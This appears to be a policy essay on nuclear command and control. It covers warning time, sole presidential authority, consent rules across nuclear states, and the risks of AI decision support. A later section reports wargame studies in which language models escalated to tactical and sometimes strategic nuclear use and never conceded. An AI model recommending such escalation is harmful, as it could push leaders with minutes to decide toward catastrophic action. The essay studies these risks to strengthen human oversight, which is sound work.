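According to Wainstein and colleagues, supporters of early-warning satellites argued in the 1960s that the satellites would give leaders time to find out what was happening and consider alternatives. Radar gave about 15 minutes' warning of missiles coming over the North Pole, and satellites were expected to give perhaps 27. Supporters cared more about this time for leaders than about the extra minutes for the forces. The first operational satellite went into orbit around 1971. By the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive's summary of Blair's work, planners had built launch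 under attack into the war plans, and earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was really in progress, had weakened. One night in November 1979, Brzezinski believed that the president would have between three and seven minutes to decide.

The 12 extra minutes of warning clearly did not give the president 12 more minutes to deliberate. This history does not prove that the planners took that time from the president, because Soviet submarines were also shortening the warning in those years, and nobody has published figures for how much time a president had to decide before and after the satellites arrived.

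Blair describes a change since the Cold War, when even the close calls did not reach the president. There are now more launches to track, and to relieve the time pressure, the procedure has to start earlier, when officers know less. As a result, presidents have received notice of ambiguous threats on several occasions, which gave them extra minutes but weaker evidence.

AI could make this worse because it can speed up the analysis of a signal but not the arrival of the next one. A satellite detects a missile soon after launch, but the northern radars cannot detect an intercontinental missile until it rises into their view several minutes later. If AI cuts the analysis of the satellite data to a few seconds, the president may hear of an attack while the chance that it is real is still 9 per cent, and then wait for the radars under great pressure to act. Software could help by finding the cause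 of a false alarm during those minutes, but a faster alert alone would not help.

A state could reserve the time that AI saves for the president by fixing in advance the earliest moment when the president may give an order. This moment would come after the radars have had time to report, and it would stay the same when the software improves. The silo forces object that every minute of waiting brings the warheads closer, and that with a submarine-launched missile there may be no time to spare. As long as a state relies on launching its silo missiles before they are destroyed, its officers will have a good operational reason to use any time that AI saves. If the state can retaliate without those missiles, its war plan doesn't require that time and the president can use it, but the state also has much less need for the few minutes that faster software could provide.

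## Choosing who deliberates and whose consent is needed

Extra time helps only if the people deciding can use it well. A rule that a human must decide doesn't specify which human, or how many. A president acting alone would satisfy it, and so would a cabinet that votes or a submarine captain with standing orders. The choice affects how long a decision takes, what knowledge informs it, and whether anyone can stop a bad one.

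### How the American president came to decide alone

The US president did not originally have sole authority to use nuclear weapons. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States could not use an atomic bomb against a third country without British consent. President Truman never gave written approval for the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The secretary of war approved the strike plan, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an article on the website The President and the Bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference".

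On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that another bomb could be dropped in about a week. The army chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. The armed forces repeatedly asked him for custody of the weapons, and he never let them hold more than nine complete ones. In September 1948 the National Security Council put his practice into a policy paper, NSC-30, which reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. In 1950 the White House claimed that, "by law", only the president could authorise their use, but no statute said so.

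Sole authority therefore began as a restraint on generals whom Truman thought too eager to use the bomb, but it offers no protection against a president who is too eager to use it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing on this problem, the first by either chamber's foreign relations committee since 1976.

It is still unclear whether a US launch order must go through the defence secretary. In *The Finger on the Button*, a study of all nine nuclear-armed states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) found that American officials contradict one another. A Pentagon official testified in 2017 that the order goes through the secretary. William Perry, a former defence secretary, said it can go directly to the commanders and that the secretary has no authority to stop it. Blair points to a legal loophole that may explain the confusion. The law puts the defence secretary in the chain of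 command unless the president directs otherwise.

### Confirming an order and contesting it

The "two-person rule" covers several arrangements below the president, as Lewis and Tertrais explain, although its name suggests that somebody has to agree with the president. Two people may have to act together physically, an official may have to verify the order, or separate chains of command may send separate orders for missiles and warheads. Four officers in two launch centres normally turn their keys at the same time to launch American silo missiles. Codes work similarly. An authentication code proves that the order came from someone entitled to give it, and an enabling code unlocks the weapon.

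These rules protect against a rogue officer or a forged message, but not against a genuine order that is foolish or illegal. Only someone with the right to withhold consent could stop such an order, and nobody in the American system has that right. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Wellerstein (2019), a historian of nuclear weapons, accepts in *NC3 Decision Making* that a crew member should not make this judgement and asks who should make it instead.

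Officers may be unable or unwilling to stop a launch, though some people argue that the military would refuse the order. In 2017 a former head of STRATCOM and the serving one both said publicly that officers could disobey an illegal order. Blair found this unconvincing, partly because STRATCOM would almost certainly be too late to stop a launch. The generals also spoke only of illegal orders, and military lawyers have already approved the war plans, which makes it hard for an officer to call a prepared option unlawful. One submarine captain has said that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order arrived in peacetime, but the same order would seem much less strange during a crisis.

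An informal veto also takes power from an elected president and gives it to people nobody chose for the purpose. During the Watergate scandal, the secretaries of defence and state reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange order from Richard Nixon. That may have been wise, but they had no authority to do it. Wellerstein thinks an ad hoc veto may be the worst arrangement, and asks those who trust in one why they would not make it formal. As things stand, neither the president nor the public can be sure whether an order would be obeyed.

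### What other nuclear states do

Most of the table below comes from Lewis and Tertrais, whose study dates from 2019 and relies on scattered official texts, memoirs and interviews.

| State | Who decides | Who else has a part | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Advisers, if the president asks them | Route of the order |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff | Whether they consent or only confirm |
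| Britain | Prime minister | Two officials who authenticate the order | Whether ministers would meet first |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff, who reportedly adds a code | Whether he could refuse |
| China | Central Military Commission | Perhaps the party's top committee | Whether anyone but Xi Jinping has a say |
| India | Prime minister, who chairs a Political Council | National security adviser, who may relay the order | Whether the council must agree |
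| Pakistan | Committee of ministers and commanders | Head of the nuclear planning staff | Whether civilians or officers prevail |

Russia may come closest to requiring a second person's consent. Its military doctrine gives the decision to the president, but three officials are thought to carry the communication briefcases used to authorise a strike. Wellerstein describes a system in which at least two of the three must act, but says outsiders do not know whether the president must be one of them. If not, the rule that restrains a reckless president would also let two subordinates start a nuclear war without him.

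British Cold War documents describe the use of nuclear weapons as a collective decision by senior ministers, although the prime minister could act for them. One historian believed that the chief of the defence staff also had to enter his codes, which would have given him a veto, but former officials vigorously dispute this. British governments have tried to deny officers any discretion once the prime minister has given the order, because they regard the decision as political.

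India's published doctrine of 2017 is hard to interpret because it describes the Political Council as the only body empowered to decide on nuclear matters, but leaves authorisation of use solely to the prime minister. In Pakistan the committee aims for consensus and can decide by majority vote if it cannot reach one. Lewis and Tertrais conclude that the military would decide in practice because it has the majority, but they count five civilians and five officers. That count is also out of date, since a constitutional amendment in November 2025 abolished one of the military posts.

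China's Central Military Commission shows how quickly a body can stop being collective. In 2019 it had seven members, with Xi Jinping the only civilian. In January 2026 the authorities put two of its generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, under investigation. According to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, this left one general serving beside Xi. Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) reports that the legislature dismissed both men in August. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping’s Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* calls the commission an extension of Xi's will and warns that he may miscalculate if only flatterers are left around him. The commission still formally exists, so an inspector who read only the rules would have missed the change.

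A similar problem arises wherever one person can hold two of the required offices. Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, may have dealt with it. According to Wellerstein, its prime minister and defence minister may both have to agree, and when one person holds both jobs, another minister takes the second role.

Critics often say that shared decisions weaken deterrence. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) report finding no evidence that adversaries consider states that decide collectively less credible. This is weak support for the view that shared decisions preserve deterrence, because adversaries may not believe that the committees matter. But it does put the burden of evidence on those who say that only a single decision-maker can deter.

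### Proposals to require consent or advice

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want to require congressional approval for any first use of nuclear weapons. The current version of their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would prohibit federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had first confirmed to the president that the United States, its territories or its allies had suffered a nuclear strike. As of March 2026, BillTrack50, a legislative database, listed no action on the bill since its referral to committee in January 2025.

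*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposed a check inside the executive branch. The defence secretary would certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The defence secretary's certificate would be another form of authentication, useful against hackers or a rogue aide. Only the attorney general's certificate would let anyone contest the order, and only on legal grounds. Betts and Waxman argue that the rule would also strengthen the president's control, because officers could obey a certified order with more confidence and would have a clear legal basis for refusing an uncertified one.

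Three specialists associated with the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, would go further. As Wellerstein describes their plan, the president could order a strike only if the next two people in line for the office, usually the vice-president and the Speaker of the House, both agreed. If neither could be reached in reasonable time, the president could decide alone.

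Lewis and Tertrais would require the president, where time and circumstances allow, to consult the vice-president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but none of them would have a veto.

| Proposal | First use | Warning of an attack | Retaliation after impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional authorisation | Needed | Apparently needed, since nothing has yet struck | Not needed once two officials confirm the strike |
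| Two certificates | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Consent of two successors | Needed | Needed if they can be reached in time | Needed if they can be reached in time |
| Consultation | Required | Only if time allows | Only if time allows |

All four proposals work best for first use. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) says that most scenarios leave time for several people to take part in the decision. Even then, each has problems. Blair thinks congressional approval might take too long if North Korea were about to strike. The approval might also remain in force after the reasons for it had gone, leaving a president free to make a terrible decision later in the crisis. Wellerstein adds that merely asking Congress could worsen the crisis, because an enemy watching the debate might well decide to strike before the vote.

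The legal certificate has a different weakness, which is that the president appoints the attorney general and can dismiss one who refuses to sign. Blair expects the certificate to become a rubber stamp unless lawyers work out firm guidelines beforehand. Even an honest attorney general would judge only whether a strike was lawful, and a lawful strike can still be a disaster. A president could also try to avoid the rule by claiming that an enemy attack was under way, and Betts and Waxman do not specify who would decide whether the exemption for such attacks applied.

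*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, objects that the present system has helped to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. But deterrence over that period had many other causes, including submarines that an enemy could not find and thousands of warheads, so the record cannot show that giving one person sole authority also helped.

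The objection from speed is much stronger when warheads may be on the way. With six and a half minutes left, finding and briefing two more people could use up all the time available. The certificates do not apply, and consultation and the successors' consent are no longer required if time runs out, so the president would decide alone when the evidence is worst. Markey's bill appears to be the exception. As it seems to be worded, launch under attack would need a vote that Congress could never hold in time, because no one can confirm a strike by missiles that have not landed. Blair interpreted the similar 2017 bill as leaving the president free to answer a confirmed nuclear attack, and lawyers could argue that missiles in flight already amount to one.

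That ambiguity matters under constitutional law. In NTI's *Risky Business*, the lawyer Mary DeRosa explains that the Supreme Court has recognised a president's authority to act in self-defence without Congress's prior authorisation. She considers two questions unresolved, namely when a president must ask Congress first and when Congress may limit nuclear use. A bill that required a vote before a response to incoming missiles would therefore have the weakest legal case. A limit on first use has a stronger case because Congress has the power to declare war, though presidents would argue that such a limit interferes with their command of the armed forces. It is also debatable whether Congress may insert officials into the executive chain of command, and Blair suggests that Congress could withhold modernisation funds until the Pentagon designed its own check. Requiring the president to consult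 others would meet the least resistance, since the president would keep full authority over the decision.

A system could allow the president to launch on warning, before impact, only if a second person agreed. If nobody could be reached, the forces would wait. The state would lose its silo missiles if the attack was real, so the rule is practical only for a state with a secure second strike. After impact, a president whose submarines had survived would usually have time to consult. Authority would have to revert to one person if the other was dead, because otherwise an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing either of them.

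### Whether people hold back

Adding people to the decision helps only if they are likely to stop a mistaken or unjustified strike. The best evidence that they would comes from "Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?" (2018), by the political scientist Reid Pauly. He used the declassified records of 26 wargames in which American officials, officers and other strategic specialists played out political and military crises. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none, so fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation. Pauly also considers whether the weapons seemed useful, what precedent using them would set, how using them would affect the country's reputation, and whether it was wrong.

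Because nobody dies in a wargame, players could be bolder than real leaders, or more careful to look sensible in front of colleagues. They also had hours or days to talk, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a president woken in the night would act.

Ordinary citizens look much less restrained. In "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans to imagine a war that began with an Iranian attack on a US aircraft carrier. In the scenario, the US invasion had stalled, and the president could either push on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. When respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When the figure was two million, support fell to just under half, but close to 60 per cent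 still said they would approve if the president chose the strike.

An earlier experiment by Sagan and Valentino with Daryl Press, "Atomic Aversion" (2013), supports the same conclusion. Respondents chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike to destroy a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Many people seem to have objected to nuclear weapons because they were unnecessary.

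These studies undercut the assumption that humans can be relied on for restraint. The respondents were not deliberating, since they answered within minutes, heard no one argue against the strike and bore no responsibility for it. But presidents and members of Congress respond to voters. The argument that killing on this scale needs the people's authority still holds, but a designer cannot assume that the people will withhold it. Requiring their consent might make a nuclear strike more legitimate without making it less likely.

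### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 President Kennedy had six days between learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing his response. He spent much of that time with a group of advisers later known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, and secretly recorded many of their meetings. On the first day Kennedy and most of the others leaned towards bombing the missile sites, but by the end of the week he had chosen a naval blockade. Two months later Kennedy said that if he and his advisers had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably have chosen less prudently, which is good evidence for reserving time to deliberate.

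The Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence for requiring more people's consent. The Joint Chiefs wanted air strikes and an invasion. When Kennedy briefed congressional leaders on 22 October, two senior senators from his own party, Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright, also argued for invading. On 27 October most of ExComm opposed removing American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy favoured the trade and approved a secret offer after talking to a smaller group, without telling the rest of ExComm.

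If Kennedy had needed a majority of his advisers for that offer, he might not have been able to make it. Consent rules should therefore apply to using nuclear weapons and never to holding back or offering terms. The group also deliberated without knowing that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

Also on 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Popular retellings often say that one of its officers, Vasily Arkhipov, saved the world. In their account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer wanted to fire the torpedo, but the rules also required Arkhipov's agreement, and he refused.

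The evidence for this is thin and comes largely from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard B-59, whose account appeared about forty years later. Orlov recalled Savitsky shouting that they would blast the Americans and ordering the crew to ready the torpedo. In his account, Savitsky then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov describes no formal vote. The captain of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. Arkhipov's account places the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew over it firing their guns.

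If the popular version is true, a consent rule worked only because Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard that boat. If Orlov is right, it was enough that the captain had someone to talk to. Neither version is a good reason to rely on human restraint, because in both an exhausted captain wanted to fire a nuclear weapon and others had to talk him out of it or refuse.

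### A group's judgement and a group's excuses

A group can supply knowledge that one person lacks and give someone a chance to object. It can also settle on a bad plan because nobody wants to break the agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis called this "groupthink" in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He used Kennedy's team as an example of both outcomes, since many of the people who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis had also approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Before the missile crisis, Kennedy had changed how they worked. He encouraged them to question one another and stayed away from some meetings so that they would speak freely.

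Size alone does not solve the problem. Wellerstein suggests that small groups may be more prone to groupthink, while members of large ones may each leave the responsibility to the others. To see how much shared responsibility could matter, suppose that someone with a veto has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a wrong order when they alone are responsible, but only 20 per cent when they share the responsibility and assume that somebody else will object. The table assumes that the members judge independently.

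| Arrangement | Each has a 50% chance of objecting | Each has a 20% chance of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a veto | 50% | 20% |
| Three people, any of whom can veto | 87.5% | 49% |
| Three people, two of whom must object | 50% | 10% |

On these invented figures, three people with separate vetoes who rely on one another do slightly worse than one person who takes the job seriously. A majority vote does much worse, because a hesitant member has to persuade another. The first row also overstates how well the American president's present advisers would do, because their objections do not bind anyone.

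Requiring several people's consent would add less protection if they all got the same briefing from the same officers, because they would be more likely to make the same mistakes. Three advisers whom the president appointed and who heard a single briefing might be hardly more of a check than one. Giving each of them a veto would also block more justified strikes. If each wrongly objected to 5 per cent of those, independently of the others, the three together would block about 14 per cent. For first use, blocking a justified strike is usually a less serious error than allowing an unjustified one, because the president can ask again the next day, while nobody can recall a missile.

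The choice of the second person matters more than the number of people. That person should have a formal veto, no fear of dismissal, and direct access to the sensor reports and outside intelligence. The president can fire the defence secretary or the attorney general but not an elected vice-president, although the vice-president usually owes the president a place on the ticket. The Speaker is more independent and may belong to the other party. But a Speaker who had never taken part in an exercise would be a poor judge of a radar track, so whoever holds the veto would have to practise using it.

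## Using AI advice without handing over the judgement

Whoever holds authority over nuclear weapons learns what is happening from other people and, increasingly, from software. Decision-support software sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for that person. They keep full authority to accept or reject its output, so using it is compatible with every official promise to keep a human in the loop, but it can still leave them with almost nothing to decide.

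Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an extreme case in which software alone processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the threat and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader is free to refuse it, but everything the leader knows about the attack comes from the same software, so the leader has no independent information to check the recommendation against.

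### How advice can empty a decision

Software can shape a decision without recommending anything, by selecting what people see. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, worries less about launch software than about AI in ordinary intelligence work. For example, an image-recognition program might pick out vehicles in drone footage, or a language model (a text-generating program such as ChatGPT) might help a staff officer define a problem. Analysts then build on the results. By the time an assessment reaches the president, nobody in the room may know that AI contributed to it.

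Lin's main concern is false confidence. An error in one model can spread through connected systems, and several reports that repeat it will look like independent confirmation. He gives the example of November 1979, when NORAD's computers displayed a simulated attack. He argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because realistic training simulations are designed to look like real attacks. This is too strong, because sensors outside the simulation showed no missiles, and software with a direct feed from them might have detected the discrepancy. But software that received only the simulated data would probably have reported an attack with high confidence.

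Software can also narrow the choice. An American president already chooses mostly from a page of prepared options, and a program that ranks them would draw attention to the top one. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) explains this using the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People tend to build the best story they can from the information they have and treat missing information as if it did not exist. They also anchor on the first answer they see, so their later estimates stay close to it. It takes effort to reject a recommendation, and more to think of an option that is not on the screen.

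According to the same chapter, faster early warning might not give leaders more time. Even a system with an excellent test record can make a rare mistake that could start a nuclear war, so someone has to verify each alarm. On Blair's estimates, instant assessment would save three minutes, so a four-minute check would leave the president with one minute less than before. This comparison assumes that a machine's assessment needs more checking than the officers' assessment it replaces, which is likely as long as nobody can follow how the machine reached it.

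Commanders can also create time pressure themselves. Israeli sources told +972 Magazine that AI systems generated so many bombing targets in Gaza that some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp". These accounts are anonymous and concern a conventional war, but the same incentives could arise in any command centre. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong takes the blame, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

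Extended meaningful human control is a proposed standard that takes the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and applies it to software that only advises. The standard requires that the people in charge be able to judge whether the software's picture of events is accurate, form a considered view of its recommendations, foresee the effects of acting on them, and discard what they do not trust. A leader who sees only a verdict cannot judge whether the picture behind it is accurate, however much authority the leader has.

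### People who trust a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's output even when it deserves trust. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn investigated who is prone to each error. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

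Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures in which the identifying features were partly or completely hidden. They had either ten or seven seconds for each. After most answers they saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did in 23 per cent of these rounds.

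The table gives the estimated chance that a participant switched after an AI suggestion. Familiarity means having heard or read about AI, knowledge is the score on a short quiz, and experience covers programming and using AI applications.

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At its peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
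| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a modest background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn think these people know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise a system's limits. If so, a short introductory course could make a novice more dependent on the software. But the switching rates include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance rather than error. A participant who never switched would have ignored good advice as well as bad. Participants followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they followed an algorithm still in testing more often than a human still in training.

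Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public because relatively junior personnel would identify aircraft. That is reasonable for their task, but military training may matter. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared the public with a sample from the US Military Academy, which trains army officers, and found that the military sample had better calibrated views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. The study describes this as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. It also warns that decisions made at the top of a military organisation can create the danger even when no individual operator is biased, and suggests experiments with teams to test this.

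These results are fairly encouraging about officers in a warning centre, but we can infer little from them about presidents, who may never have trained with the software and would face a much harder decision than identifying whose aircraft is in a picture.

### What language models choose in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested what the models would do. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most language models escalated in wargames between invented countries, often suddenly and, in rare cases, to the point of using nuclear weapons. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues also found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now obsolete, and two studies from 2026 used newer ones.

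In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The games covered seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

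| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from small numbers. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of games against itself, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini's was deliberate, while simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's. Press coverage popularised a figure of 95 per cent, which AI Frontiers repeats as the rate at which models "reached for the nuclear trigger". In Payne's results, that figure is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, though actual use was still very common.

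No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they belonged to. If the deadlines did cause the difference, a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline could recommend escalation when a president had only minutes to question it.

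*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models single questions instead of running long games. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences, and eight American and Chinese models answered each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend that a named nuclear-armed state choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

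Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the escalation answers were nuclear. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers. The answers were unstable, though. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent the model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The rate of nuclear choices also varied by country, averaging 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by four to eight percentage points for three of the models.

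Some of this instability comes from the test settings, which allowed randomness in the answers. Engineers could make a model's answers more consistent, but Jensen and colleagues point out that consistent answers are not necessarily safe.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers in the benchmark. Payne's games gave it more opportunities, at about 16 turns on average, but a 2 per cent chance on each of 16 independent turns would lead to nuclear use in only about 28 per cent of games. The way researchers pose the problem therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a defence ministry cannot tell from either study how the model would behave in a military system with its own instructions and data.

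Simulations may be more useful for planning than for testing a future adviser. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that the King's College games offer limited insight into real escalation. He gives doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames to a language model, then runs scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times to map how events might unfold. Nuclear first use tended to appear when a state was about to lose a regional war, not when the state was collapsing. Keay reports that human exercises led to the same conclusion, but he had already given the model insights from such exercises, which weakens the confirmation. The method could still help planners find possibilities they had missed, and they would have time to discard the bad ones.

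### Whether a leader would follow the advice

Peter Singer, a specialist in military technology, argues in AI Frontiers that no government will delegate a nuclear launch to AI or blindly follow its advice. He reasons that political leaders trust their own judgement, that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to share power, and that a democratic leader who proposed either step would face a public outcry. He also cites a study of over 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He would rather people focus on arms races, misperception and weapons that leave less time to respond.

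Singer is probably right that leaders won't openly hand over the decision, although governments that fear decapitation have a stronger motive to do so than he allows. But a president who would never obey a machine still relies on someone's account of what the satellites detected. Singer himself notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online, and that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. If the first idea comes from software, it can influence even a president who does not intend to defer to software.

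The simulations can reveal that a model's recommendation changes when someone asks again or changes the country in the scenario, which is a good reason to distrust a single answer. But no leader took part in them, so they cannot show whether a president would accept a bad recommendation, or would have decided better without it. Jensen and colleagues also collected no human answers to their scenarios, so their results do not show whether the models are more or less aggressive than people.

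### Whether people can oversee a fast machine

Hill and Gerras (2026), professors at the US Army War College, think the American military's plan for people to work with AI rests on unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that people and machines have complementary strengths and will therefore do better together. They argue that people become a bottleneck in a fast system and then improvise to relieve the pressure. People may approve recommendations in batches without knowing what each contains, accept whatever the machine proposes, or change its settings without permission so that it handles more decisions by itself. Officials may still say there is a human in the loop when that person is at best on the loop. Hill and Gerras even suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person using AI for support.

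Their subject is intense conventional war, in which sensors and drones generate a constant stream of decisions. A president faces far fewer decisions and, with a secure second strike, can take hours over the most important one. The argument applies better to warning centres than to the president. In the first half of 1980, American duty officers held about 12 routine conferences a day on missile data. Officers who deal with that many harmless events would be tempted to accept the software's "harmless" classifications without checking them.

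The case for AI support starts from the same shortage of time. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro argues that machines are good at spotting unusual patterns and working out flight paths, and that leaving this work to them would give people more time to consider the consequences of a response. Scharre, her opponent, answers that AI might be right 80 or 90 per cent of the time, which is good enough for many jobs but not this one. He offered that figure only as an illustration. His better point is that a system which works well in peacetime earns people's trust and may then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

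Both can be right because they concern different tasks. Calculating a flight path has a correct answer, and engineers can test the software on thousands of ordinary launches. They have no comparable way to test a program's judgement of whether an adversary means to start a nuclear war, or of how to respond. Hill and Gerras's objection still applies to any task whose output arrives faster than people can examine it, so designers have to choose the tasks first and then control how the results reach people.

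### Deciding which tasks to exclude

Lin offers five principles for these choices. People remain the most important element in nuclear command and control. A state should judge its use of AI together with its forces and plans, since a false warning is more dangerous if the state would launch before incoming missiles hit. It should not rely on agreements with rivals to limit AI, because Lin considers such agreements unverifiable. It can reduce the risks of its own AI through restraint. It can also use AI to strengthen human control, for instance by recognising who has permission to enter a weapons site.

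To guide that restraint, he lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to four tasks and extends some of his examples.

| Condition | Predicting repairs | Planning missile routes in peacetime | Assessing a missile warning | Recommending a response in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Companies do similar work | Yes | Partly | Partly | Hardly |
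| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Minutes at most | Often only minutes |
| Reviewers can compare it with a known truth | Yes | Partly | Only for ordinary launches | No |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Yes | If raw sensor reports remain available | If staff keep their skills |
| Someone can limit the damage from a failure | Yes | Yes | Until an order goes out | Until an order goes out |

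By this reasoning, a designer should not let AI recommend nuclear use, rank the options during a crisis, or be the only judge of whether an attack is under way. AI could still detect launches, calculate flight paths, translate messages and look for faulty sensors. An inspector can check fairly easily whether this kind of rule is being followed.

The rule has a drawback, because a president may most need help when no prepared option fits. Software could provide some of that help by calculating the likely deaths and damage from an option that a person has proposed. Exclusions also do not cover the intelligence systems that supply information to the nuclear ones. Shanahan wants leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in intelligence assessments that support nuclear options. The disclosure should identify the particular claims that depend on AI, because a general label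 would soon lose its value if it appeared on nearly every document.

### Recording a human assessment first

When AI assesses a warning, officers could enter their own view before the software shows them its result. The software can run while they work, so this adds little delay. Entering their view first prevents them from anchoring on the AI's answer and leaves a record of when they changed their minds.

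A calculation with invented numbers shows the value of independent judgement. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of false alarms, officers working independently recognise 80 per cent, and a doubt from either is enough to hold up a response. Out of 100 false alarms, the two together would miss two. If the officers followed the software half the time, they would miss six. If they always followed it, they would miss ten, as many as the software alone. Allowing either to hold up a response would also delay more responses to real attacks.

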